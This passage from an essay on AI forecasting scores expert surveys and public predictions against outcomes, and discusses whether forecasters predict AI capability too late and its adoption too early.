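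The dates still depended heavily on the wording. Respondents to the year question thought machines would be able to do every task in 17 years, while answers to the chance question implied 34 years. The paper acknowledges signs that these experts are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions, and notes that they disagreed widely with one another.

The 2023 survey also added seven milestones, including solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, without further human help. Respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could solve such a problem or prove theorems fit for a top journal. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey. Respondents had brought their dates forward after ChatGPT, but they still badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

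### The 2016 list in December 2026

Ten years have passed since the first survey, so more of its forecasts can be scored. The table gives the median answer to the year question for eight milestones. For four of them, it uses Alexander's June 2023 verdict that the milestone had not yet happened, which is enough to set a limit on the error.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | What happened | Error of 2016 forecast (years) | Ratio |
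|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for top journals, routinely and unaided | 2066 | 2037 | Arguably met in late 2026 | about +40 | 4.9 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | Almost certainly feasible by July 2026 | at least +25 | at least 3.5 |
| Write a high-marked school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Met in 2023 | 0 | 1 |
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2026 | 2032 | Met in April 2026 | +0.2 | 1 |
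| Compose a Top 40 song | 2026 | 2029 | Not met by June 2023 | at most +3 | at most 1.4 |
| Fold laundry like a shop assistant | late 2021 | 2027 | Not met by June 2023 | −1.5 or worse | at most 0.8 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2021 | 2025 | Not met by June 2023 | −2 or worse | at most 0.7 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not met by June 2023 | −3 or worse | at most 0.6 |

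The two mathematical rows need interpretation. The Putnam verdict is an inference from the perfect olympiad marks of July 2026, since the systems that earned them would be unlikely to fail at another timed contest with known solutions. The theorem milestone is stricter because it requires AI to work autonomously and to choose the theorems as well as prove them. A mathematician guided the approach of the Riemann proof, and people chose the famous problems. A strict judge could therefore consider this milestone unmet, but it would have to stay unmet until 2066 for the forecast to be right.

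The race is the most striking success. On 19 April 2026 a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Honor ran the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026). The men's world record is 57 minutes 20 seconds. At the robot's average pace, 5 km takes just under 12 minutes, and the fastest people need about 12.5 minutes. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that the robot steered itself.

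A forecaster who watched the 2025 race would have thought the date forecast in 2016 absurd. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, reports that only six of the 21 robots finished that year. All six took more than two and a half hours, and most of the robots could hardly move without an operator's guidance. The 2022 respondents put the race ten years away, just as the 2016 respondents had, and so were about six years too late. The 2016 forecast was right to within three months, but the respondents who were asked for a probability had given the event only a 30% chance by then. The accuracy of that forecast may owe a lot to luck, since it came from only a dozen or so people and nearly half the answers in the list were "ten years".

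The chance question asked for the probability of each milestone being met within ten years, so its answers could be checked in the middle of 2026. The probabilities add up to 12.9 of the 32 milestones. Alexander had counted 11 as met by June 2023, and the race and the Putnam bring the total to at least 13, so these respondents were about right or too late. The year question implies a higher total, roughly 19, because its median was ten years or less for 28 of the milestones. For the half of the sample that answered it to have been about right, six more of the remaining tasks must have become feasible since June 2023. Translating as well as an untrained bilingual person and reading aloud like a voice actor are plausible candidates. If fewer than six have, the survey leans late on the chance question and early on the year question.

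### Language and mathematics early, games and robots late?

The errors in the 2016 list of forecasts depended more on subject matter than on general optimism. Levermore noticed in 2023 that text and programming had moved faster than forecast, and games and robotics more slowly. Ten of the 32 milestones involve playing a game or controlling a robot. By his rough estimates of the probabilities, about four of those should have been feasible by early 2023, but only poker was. Of the other 22, about five should have been feasible, and nine were. The totals, nine expected and ten observed, nearly match because the forecasts that were too early offset those that were too late.

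The pattern has held since then for mathematics, which now has by far the largest errors on the list, but not for robots in general. Besides the half-marathon, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in August 2026, against a human record of 9.58, as ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports. The forecast for laundry, however, was too early. Running repeats one movement and is easily timed, while laundry involves handling soft objects that never lie the same way twice.

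Several of the game milestones also demanded more than winning. The StarCraft program had to play from a video of the screen. The Atari program had 20 minutes to practise. A Go program had to beat the best players after about 50,000 games, the number Lee had probably played in his life, whereas AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million against itself. These conditions test how quickly a machine learns, and forecasters who had just watched AlphaGo may have underestimated how much harder that is than winning. The new card game was still one of the tasks not done in Cotra's August check, *hurtling through 2026* (2026), so the difficulty seems to persist.

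Angry Birds has no such condition, and respondents in both 2016 and 2022 expected AI to master it before any other task. AI had still not done so in 2023, perhaps only because no well-funded laboratory had tried. Respondents were forecasting what a laboratory could do within a year if it chose to, but Levermore and Alexander could observe only what laboratories had done. When nobody with a large budget has attempted a game, the two can differ by years, and scoring by results will make the forecast look more premature than it was. Likewise, DeepMind's StarCraft program ranked above 99.8% of human players in 2019, and an all-out effort might have beaten the champions soon after.

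If that is right, some of the forecasts that appear too early were not, and the 2016 survey's forecasts tended more toward being too late than its scores suggest. The balance between early and late forecasts also depends on what Grace's team chose to ask. A list with ten mathematical milestones and two games would have made the same researchers look far too cautious, and a list of household chores might have made them look too optimistic.

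## Do forecasters err late on ability and early on use?

Grace and her colleagues asked only what machines would be able to do, so their surveys can't show whether forecasters make a different mistake about use. Many people who follow AI think experts predict the success of learned methods too late and their adoption too early, which would explain the errors on both Go and radiology.

### Patel's remark and Amara's law

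Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI models keep getting more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". A person's timeline is the time they expect to pass before AI can do nearly all human work. Patel opened an earlier post, *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), with a similar remark by the economist Rudiger Dornbusch, that things take longer to happen than people expect and then happen faster.

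The older version is Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a think tank, but nobody seems sure when he said it. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) gives 1978, while Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, reports that colleagues remembered it from some time in the 1960s or 1970s. Farnam Street's *Gates’ Law* adds that people also credit a similar line to Bill Gates. In 1965 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider was already calling a similar saying, about what people can do in one year and in five or ten, "a modern maxim".

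People often cite Amara's law together with Patel's remark, but the law distinguishes short-range forecasts from long-range ones, not ability from use. Digitopoly's *Amara’s Law* (2026) attributes the error to excited people forgetting the mundane reasons why a new technology has little immediate effect, and forgetting that effects compound.

Suppose a product has 0.5% of a market and its share doubles every year, while a forecaster expects it to gain three percentage points a year. After three years the forecast is 9.5% and the true share is 4%. After six years the forecast is 18.5% and the true share is 32%. The forecast is too high for the first four years and too low from the fifth. If use generally grows like this, forecasts of it will be too early over a few years and too late over a few decades. Patel's remark does not include this reversal.

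### Ability plus delay

The view is easier to examine as a sum:

date of use = date of ability + delay

The delay is the time between a learned method's matching the established one and people's using it in practice. The forecast errors add up in the same way:

error on use = error on ability + error on delay

Suppose a forecaster predicts in 2020 that a program will match professionals at some task in 2030, and assumes that employers will switch to it at once. The program matches them in 2025, but employers take twelve years to switch.

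| | Forecast | Actual | Error (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2030 | 2025 | +5 | 2 |
| Delay | 0 years | 12 years | −12 | – |
| Use | 2030 | 2037 | −7 | 0.6 |

This person's single date was too late for ability and too early for use. In 2025 a critic could fairly have called the forecast too cautious, and in 2031 another could have called it hype. The two errors also partly cancel. If the person had dated ability correctly and still assumed no delay, they would have forecast use in 2025, which is twelve years too early instead of seven.

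A forecast can be too late on ability and too early on use only when the delay between the two is long. If employers had needed two years, they would have switched in 2027, and the forecast of 2030 would have been five years too late on ability and three years too late on use. ECMWF put a learned weather model into service 27 months after the first strong one appeared, so a meteorologist who predicted ability several years too late and allowed for no delay would have been late on both.

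The test for ability also has to be fixed in advance. In radiology, the delay between ability and use is nine years so far if it is counted from the 2017 result on pneumonia, but it has not started if ability means reading every kind of scan. By picking an easy enough test, a defender of the view can attribute almost any forecast of use that came too early to a long delay after ability.

### Why the delay might last decades

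The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument for long delays in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use the methods) and adoption, and argue that each has its own speed limit. They expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades, as electricity's did. They describe this as their median outcome but give no probabilities, so nobody will be able to score the forecast precisely.

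Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, lists the limits on adoption. A model has to become reliable enough to build a product on. Passing the bar exam doesn't mean a model can do a lawyer's job, which is different work from answering exam questions. Users then have to learn the product, firms have to reorganise around it, as factories did for electric power, and legislators may have to change the law. Slow adoption also holds back the technology itself, because some products, such as self-driving cars, improve only through use. In such cases the two parts of the sum are not independent, since a longer delay in adoption also delays full ability.

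By this argument, use would grow slowly even if AI kept improving quickly. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that people mistake deployment for diffusion. A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't mean they use it. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

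They also cite Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, who in 2021 forecast what the world would look like in 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", and say he conceded that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong in direction. This is good evidence that social effects are harder to predict, but weaker evidence that forecasters date them too early, because getting an effect's direction wrong is different from expecting it too soon.

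Their position has shifted slightly since. In September 2025 they wrote that the argument would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from AI improving itself. The change makes the argument harder to refute, since a sudden jump in use would now count as the exception.

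In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected abilities to keep improving quickly but held that human and organisational change would still set the pace. They also criticised people who treat existing institutions as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example. So governments and firms can shorten at least part of the delay, which makes the delay hard to forecast from history alone.

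Past technologies have also spread at different speeds. Electricity took more than 30 years to reach farms after it reached the cities, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), and the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two. Anthropic has a commercial interest in AI, and first use is only the start of adoption in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. But if delays are getting shorter, a forecaster who reasons from electricity will expect AI to come into use later than it does.

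### Patel's objection to slow diffusion

Patel rejects this explanation of his own observation, calling the idea that firms are merely slow to adopt AI a "cope". He thinks the models still lack the abilities that most jobs need. A biologist told him that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model for that. Patel answers that nobody will build a training process for every small judgment in every laboratory, and that people are valuable because they learn to make these judgments on the job. He also borrows an argument from Steven Byrnes, another writer on AI, that skilled immigrants join the economy at once, so a machine with their abilities would too.

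Patel and Narayanan agree that systems do well on tests before they are widely used, but disagree about why. Narayanan thinks the ability has largely arrived and the delay before use is long, while Patel thinks the ability is still to come and the delay after it will be short. Use would therefore spread gradually on Narayanan's account and suddenly on Patel's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a stronger version of Patel's position, in which very capable systems would adapt themselves to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems.

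Some of the delay fits both accounts. A firm may need a system to succeed 99 times in 100, while METR's time horizon, which Cotra forecast, measures the length of tasks that AI completes half the time. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan helped write a proposal to measure reliability separately from accuracy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time are roughly a quarter as long as those it completes half the time. It also reports that task length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, AI would reach 80% on a given task two doublings, or about 14 months, after reaching 50%.

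The wait for 99% reliability is longer. If an AI system fails at a constant rate per hour of work, the tasks it completes 99% of the time are about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. Closing that gap takes about six doublings of task length, or three and a half years. A forecaster who dates ability from the first headline about a task can therefore be several years early on use, even if no regulator or manager causes a delay. The calculation is rough and covers only software tasks, but it suggests that reliability alone can't explain the decades in Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast.

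### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The best direct test so far is a survey that asked people to forecast both AI's test scores and its effects on the world. AI Digest asked where things would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers from 421 people. The respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Some 73% claimed professional or academic experience of AI, but four in five of those had five years of it or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, which puts the group close to Patel's "short timelines people".

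Respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The last column of the table shows how many of these ranges contained it. If the group were well calibrated, about 80% would.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
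| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest problems | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

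The group did well on the five tests. Two medians were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high, and on average 81% of the ranges contained the result. The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the final score, the median from after it was about 10% above, and combining the two groups gave 40%.

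Among the tests, respondents' largest error was on Cybench, which measures hacking ability. Some called it a hard benchmark and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores for fear of alarming regulators and the public. Respondents made a similar error about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many respondents had doubted that models could give useful help to people without expert training.

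The revenue forecast is the most important for Patel's remark because it was the only question about AI use. It was too low by almost half. Revenue here means the current rate of income scaled up to a year. Epoch AI considered whether respondents had confused this with the total for 2025, but found only two clear cases among the 33 written explanations. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. With December figures, the total would have been about $6.4 billion. Tripling, the top of the range that many respondents expected, would have brought that to only $19.2 billion, but actual revenue grew about 4.8 times.

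Epoch AI concluded that the results largely support Patel's remark, with revenue as a possible exception, but that seems too generous. The tests support the first half of the remark, that models improve about as fast as enthusiasts expect. Revenue, the survey's only measure of use, counts against the second half, because it was much higher than even the enthusiasts had expected. The overestimate of public concern doesn't support the remark, because worry about technology is neither ability nor use. The tests can't settle the argument about usefulness either, because respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the scores about as well as those who expected them sooner.

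Revenue has continued to rise quickly. TMTPost's *Anthropic还得继续“狂奔”* cites Anthropic's prospectus for revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion and more than twice what all three companies were earning at the end of 2025. But Blodget also calculated that revenue barely grew between July and September, so the next forecast could as easily be too high as too low.

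### What counts as use

A defender of the view can reply that revenue measures spending by a minority of heavy users, while use in most people's sense is still thin. The figures for the United States in 2025 allow almost any answer:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Employees who say they use AI at work | 40% |
| Firms that use AI in at least one function, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who say AI does at least some of their work | 21% |
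| Firms that use AI in at least one function | 18% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 0.5–3.5% |

The first figure is Anthropic's, the 21% comes from a Pew survey that Margondai and colleagues cite, and the last is Narayanan's. The two figures for firms come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses a US Census Bureau survey conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Among firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer.

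A 2020 prediction that "a fifth of American work" would involve AI by 2025 was too late, right or far too early, depending on which row of the table is used. People who cite fast adoption and people who cite slow adoption can therefore both be correct about the data. The evidence that forecasters are early on use is strongest for the most demanding kind of use, in which a learned method replaces the people doing a job. For spending and first adoption, however, the forecasts in the survey were too late.

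The claim that forecasters err late on ability also has exceptions, since the 2016 forecasts for laundry, StarCraft and Angry Birds came too early. Lack of effort might explain the error on Angry Birds, but companies have worked on household robots for years, and Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

### Checking, physical work and permission

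If the distinction between ability and use is a poor way to separate forecasts that came too early from those that came too late, another distinction may work better. Forecasts may come too late where people can check results easily, where nothing has to move in the physical world, or where nobody outside the project has to give permission. We can't tell which of these conditions matters from Go, protein structures, weather forecasts and mathematics, because they meet all three, so we need cases that meet only some of them.

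| Forecast | Cheap to check? | Physical work? | Outside permission? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Too early |
| Cheaper clean hydrogen and carbon removal | Yes | Yes | For the plants | Too early |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | Yes | Yes | No | Right in 2016, too late in 2022 |
| Read all scans better than radiologists | No | No | Only for use | Too early |
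| Beat the best Angry Birds players | Yes | No | No | Too early |

None of the three explanations covers every case in the table. Physical work explains the errors about laundry and the climate technologies that the tournament's forecasters overestimated, but not those about the running robot or radiology. The need for permission can't explain why a machine fails to fold a shirt or why Hinton's forecast of ability was too early.

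Even where permission from the top matters, it may not be enough. The White House and the Pentagon have both ordered the American armed forces to adopt AI quickly. But in a 2026 paper, summarised in GovAI's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, former Army aviation officer Jake Steckler expects organisational, technical and operational barriers to slow them. AI already plays a growing role in intelligence analysis and decision support, but Steckler expects more trouble with physical systems such as autonomous drones. This is also a forecast, though he interviewed the people doing the work.

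Ease of checking fits the cases better if it means that a system can make many attempts quickly and easily and get a score for each. Anyone can see whether a shirt is folded, but a robot needs minutes and a real shirt for every attempt, while AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself. Attempts with hydrogen plants take even longer. A self-driving car or a radiology program can train on old recordings, but its rarest and worst failures hardly ever appear in them. There is also a reason to expect this pattern, since learned methods improve by training on scored attempts. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks with easily verified results, where AI has progressed rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Angry Birds remains an exception, and this definition was adjusted to fit known cases,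 so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

### Forecasts that could separate the explanations

Several open forecasts are on different sides of these lines.

| Open forecast | Due | Kind | Cheap scored attempts? | Physical work? | Outside permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time (LEAP experts) | 2030 | Ability | Yes | No | No |
| A robot folds laundry like a shop assistant (Grace's 2022 survey) | 2027 | Ability | No | Yes | No |
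| AI could cut the hours radiologists need by a third (Langlotz) | 2030 | Use | No | No | Yes |
| 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips are driverless (LEAP experts) | 2027 | Use | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI laboratories earn hundreds of billions of dollars (Patel) | 2030 | Use | Partly | No | Mostly no |

If forecasters predict ability too late and use too early, the forecasts for software tasks and laundry should come true ahead of their dates, and those for radiology, driverless cars and revenue should come true behind theirs. If the ease of making and scoring attempts matters most, the software forecast should come true early and the laundry forecast late, though both are about ability. If the need for permission matters most, the radiology and driverless car forecasts should come true late, while the laundry and revenue forecasts should not.

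The software forecast already looks too late. In the April and May 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours 80% of the time. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes. If that length doubles every seven months, it will pass eight hours in early 2027, about three years before the experts' median date and a year before the superforecasters' median of 2028.

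The same experts expected artificial general intelligence much later. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed, with a median year of 2050 in that case. By the panel's definition, such a system must be on sale, outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as a person. The gap between 2030 and 2050 may reflect a belief like Patel's that impressive test results leave out much of what jobs require. If so, these experts think AI will need the extra years to gain the missing abilities.

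AI Digest's 2026 survey will give an answer sooner. It closed in January 2026 and, according to the AI Futures Project, again covers test scores, revenue and public opinion, along with "uplift", the improvement in people's work when they use AI. If the respondents again forecast too little revenue but forecast too much uplift, customers will have bought AI faster than expected and gained less from it than expected. Patel's remark would then be right about usefulness, but the usual version of the view would still be wrong about adoption.

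## Whose forecasts are counted, and which are remembered

People who wrote Go programs, ran weather models or predicted protein structures made most of the forecasts whose dates were too late. Company heads made most of the forecasts about driverless cars whose dates were too early, and the early forecast about radiologists came from a man who had helped invent the machine learning method. Go and driverless cars therefore differ in who made the forecasts as well as in the task. The apparent bias may come from who made the forecasts, or from which ones people wrote down and repeated.

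### What forecasters know and what they gain

Specialists in the established method know best where the task is hard, but they also have reasons to prefer a late date, because their grants, their students and the value of their experience depend on the method lasting. The forecasts of Levy, Coulom and Palmer fit this pattern, since all three were years too late. But Hsu and Yamashita, also specialists, missed by no more than about a year. The radiologists Dreyer and Langlotz had more at stake than any Go programmer when they said that AI would not replace their profession. So far they have been right and Hinton has been wrong, so self-interest alone is not a good reason to dismiss a forecast.

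Researchers who build learned methods know how fast those methods are improving, but often know less about the work the methods would take over, as Hinton admitted about radiology. Forecasting an early date helps them attract students and money. Even without that motive, they may forecast early dates because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field, according to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. In public statements since 2000, the median date forecast for human-level AI was 2033 among researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2051 among other AI researchers and 2101 among people in neither field who were not futurists, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

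AI Impacts concedes that the AGI researchers may simply know more. The groups also have only 13, 16 and six people. And the machine-learning researchers whom Grace's team surveyed in 2016 made forecasts about mathematics that were decades too late, which is hard to explain if the field is full of optimists.

Company heads gain the most from forecasting an early date, since it helps them raise money, and none of the 18 executives' forecasts about driverless cars that Brooks could check came true. But company heads also see new systems months before outsiders do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

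Todd's rule of thumb is that things the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. By that rule, their forecasts were at most a year early, but the actual wait was up to three times as long as predicted.

Todd also has an interest in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Critics accused his article of repeating company hype, but its figures for the end of 2026 turned out too low. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which published the article, also reviewed forecasts by group in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. It judged company leaders to be among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic.

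Superforecasters have no reason to favour early or late dates, because they gain only from being right. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that they stay accurate over several years of questions about geopolitics. That skill may not carry over to AI. In geopolitics, a forecaster who leans towards predicting no change is usually right, but AI test scores rarely go a year without changing. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than the domain experts did to the results AI actually achieved.

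The superforecasters have since revised their views more than the experts have. LEAP asked its panel in 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology like electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

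Some comparisons help show whether errors come from the forecaster or the task. In the 2022 tournament, the same people expected progress too late in AI and too early in climate technology. When different groups forecast AI progress, most erred in the same direction, by different amounts. Company leaders are the exception in Todd's comparison, but they mostly choose what to forecast, while the other groups answer a list of questions.

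### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), an influential study, seemed to show that expertise made no difference to predictions of human-level AI, meaning a machine about as capable as a person in general rather than at a single task. The predictions it analysed came from a literature search by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date.

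Stuart Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so 2020 to 2045 became 2032. When someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median date. He did not adjust the dates of the few predictions about machines somewhat below or above human level. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that this method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same.

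Gaps of fifty years between the predictions were common. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular explanations. One was the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts later checked whether younger forecasters predicted much longer waits than older ones, as the law implies, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, or practically zero.

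The data were a better fit for the other explanation, that people always expect AI in about twenty years, soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts and from past forecasters who had been wrong.

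In May 2016, Katja Grace reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. The data had no column for expertise. Eight columns recorded how each forecaster had reached the date, for example from a model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken the "expert authority" column for a list of experts, since it marked 62 predictions, the same as their number of experts.

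That label covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both groups because they had only sometimes given reasons. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was also counted as a non-expert because of the mix-up.

Both accepted the correction. Sotala (2016), in a reply also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, argued that the broader conclusion, that AI experts are bad at dating AI, survived. It also rested on the experts' disagreement with one another, on past failures, and on psychological research about which skills people can learn. Armstrong sorted the predictions again, this time into four groups:

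| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These groups seem to differ. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", but he saw a tendency to choose 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. This tendency is weaker evidence of error than it seems. If one person in 1960 and another in 2010 both say twenty years, at least one must be wrong, but most of the predictions in the collection were made within twenty years of one another, so many of them could still be right.

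The study also did not measure accuracy, only how far ahead people looked. The median of the 95 dates was 2030, so about half of them cannot yet be shown to have been too early. The sample was also narrow. AI Impacts removed duplicates and doubtful entries and added some predictions it knew of, which left 65. Muehlhauser found that 46 of those came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews of 2011–2012. By 2018 AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*, though that figure includes survey answers.

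### When expert judgement is reliable

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the mistaken finding about experts because nobody had yet noticed the error. Its main argument doesn't depend on that finding. It draws on earlier research which found that the quality of expert judgement depends mostly on the task. Experts do well when the same kind of problem comes up repeatedly, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. They do badly on one-off questions whose answers come years later or never.

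Predictions of when a learned method will take over nearly always lack regular feedback. Palmer's colleagues learn every day whether yesterday's weather forecast was right, but a forecast about the future of weather models comes due only once. Someone can therefore be an expert on a task and have no practice at predicting when it will be automated. Steinhardt's contest came closer to providing regular feedback because its questions came due every year, and some forecasters corrected for the surprise on MATH within weeks.

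Forecasters can be more accurate if they break up the question. Armstrong and colleagues advise asking experts for a simple model instead of a date, then deriving the date from it. Hsu did something like this for Go by working from hardware and search depth, and Yamashita extended a measured trend. Their dates were the two closest among the Go forecasts made years ahead.

The paper also distinguishes "grind", which needs only more work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well, and the standard example is the steady growth in the power of computer chips. For insight, the paper asked how anyone could predict when mathematicians would solve the Riemann hypothesis. The proof of November 2026 supports the view that insight is hard to predict, since the Metaculus median was 33 years too late. But the proof also blurs the distinction, because it needed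 insight and an AI model helped to find it. Companies had spent years improving such models with more computing power and better training, which was partly grind.

Well-qualified experts can make bad forecasts even when they approach the problem sensibly. In 1955 four of the best-qualified people in computing proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They divided the problem of intelligence into sensible parts and expected that ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of them in two months. Armstrong and colleagues judge that this was the most reliable estimate available at the time, but it was badly wrong. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no training in the field, correctly predicted that the optimism would fade because computers could not cope with ambiguity and context. Nobody in 1965 had a good way to tell that he was worth listening to,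 and he also wrongly suggested that computers were near their limit.

Even a forecaster who gets feedback may not use it. In a 1999 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge whether each had come true by 2011. The volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. That is a respectable record for such specific claims made ten years ahead. But reviews that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 correct, or 127 of 147 in another count. The gap is a reason to be cautious about any forecaster's own scorecard, including those of Brooks and Cotra, though both recorded misses.

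### Which forecasts people repeat

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years". Writers still use the line to show how wrong AI experts can be. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found the article full of errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing.

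Two years later Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI, and hardly anyone quotes the results. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on Sotala's behalf, lists 63 answers about when computers would reach adult human level. Nobody chose five years, one person chose ten years, 16 chose 20 years, and 20 chose 50 years. The largest group, 26 people, correctly chose more than 50 years.

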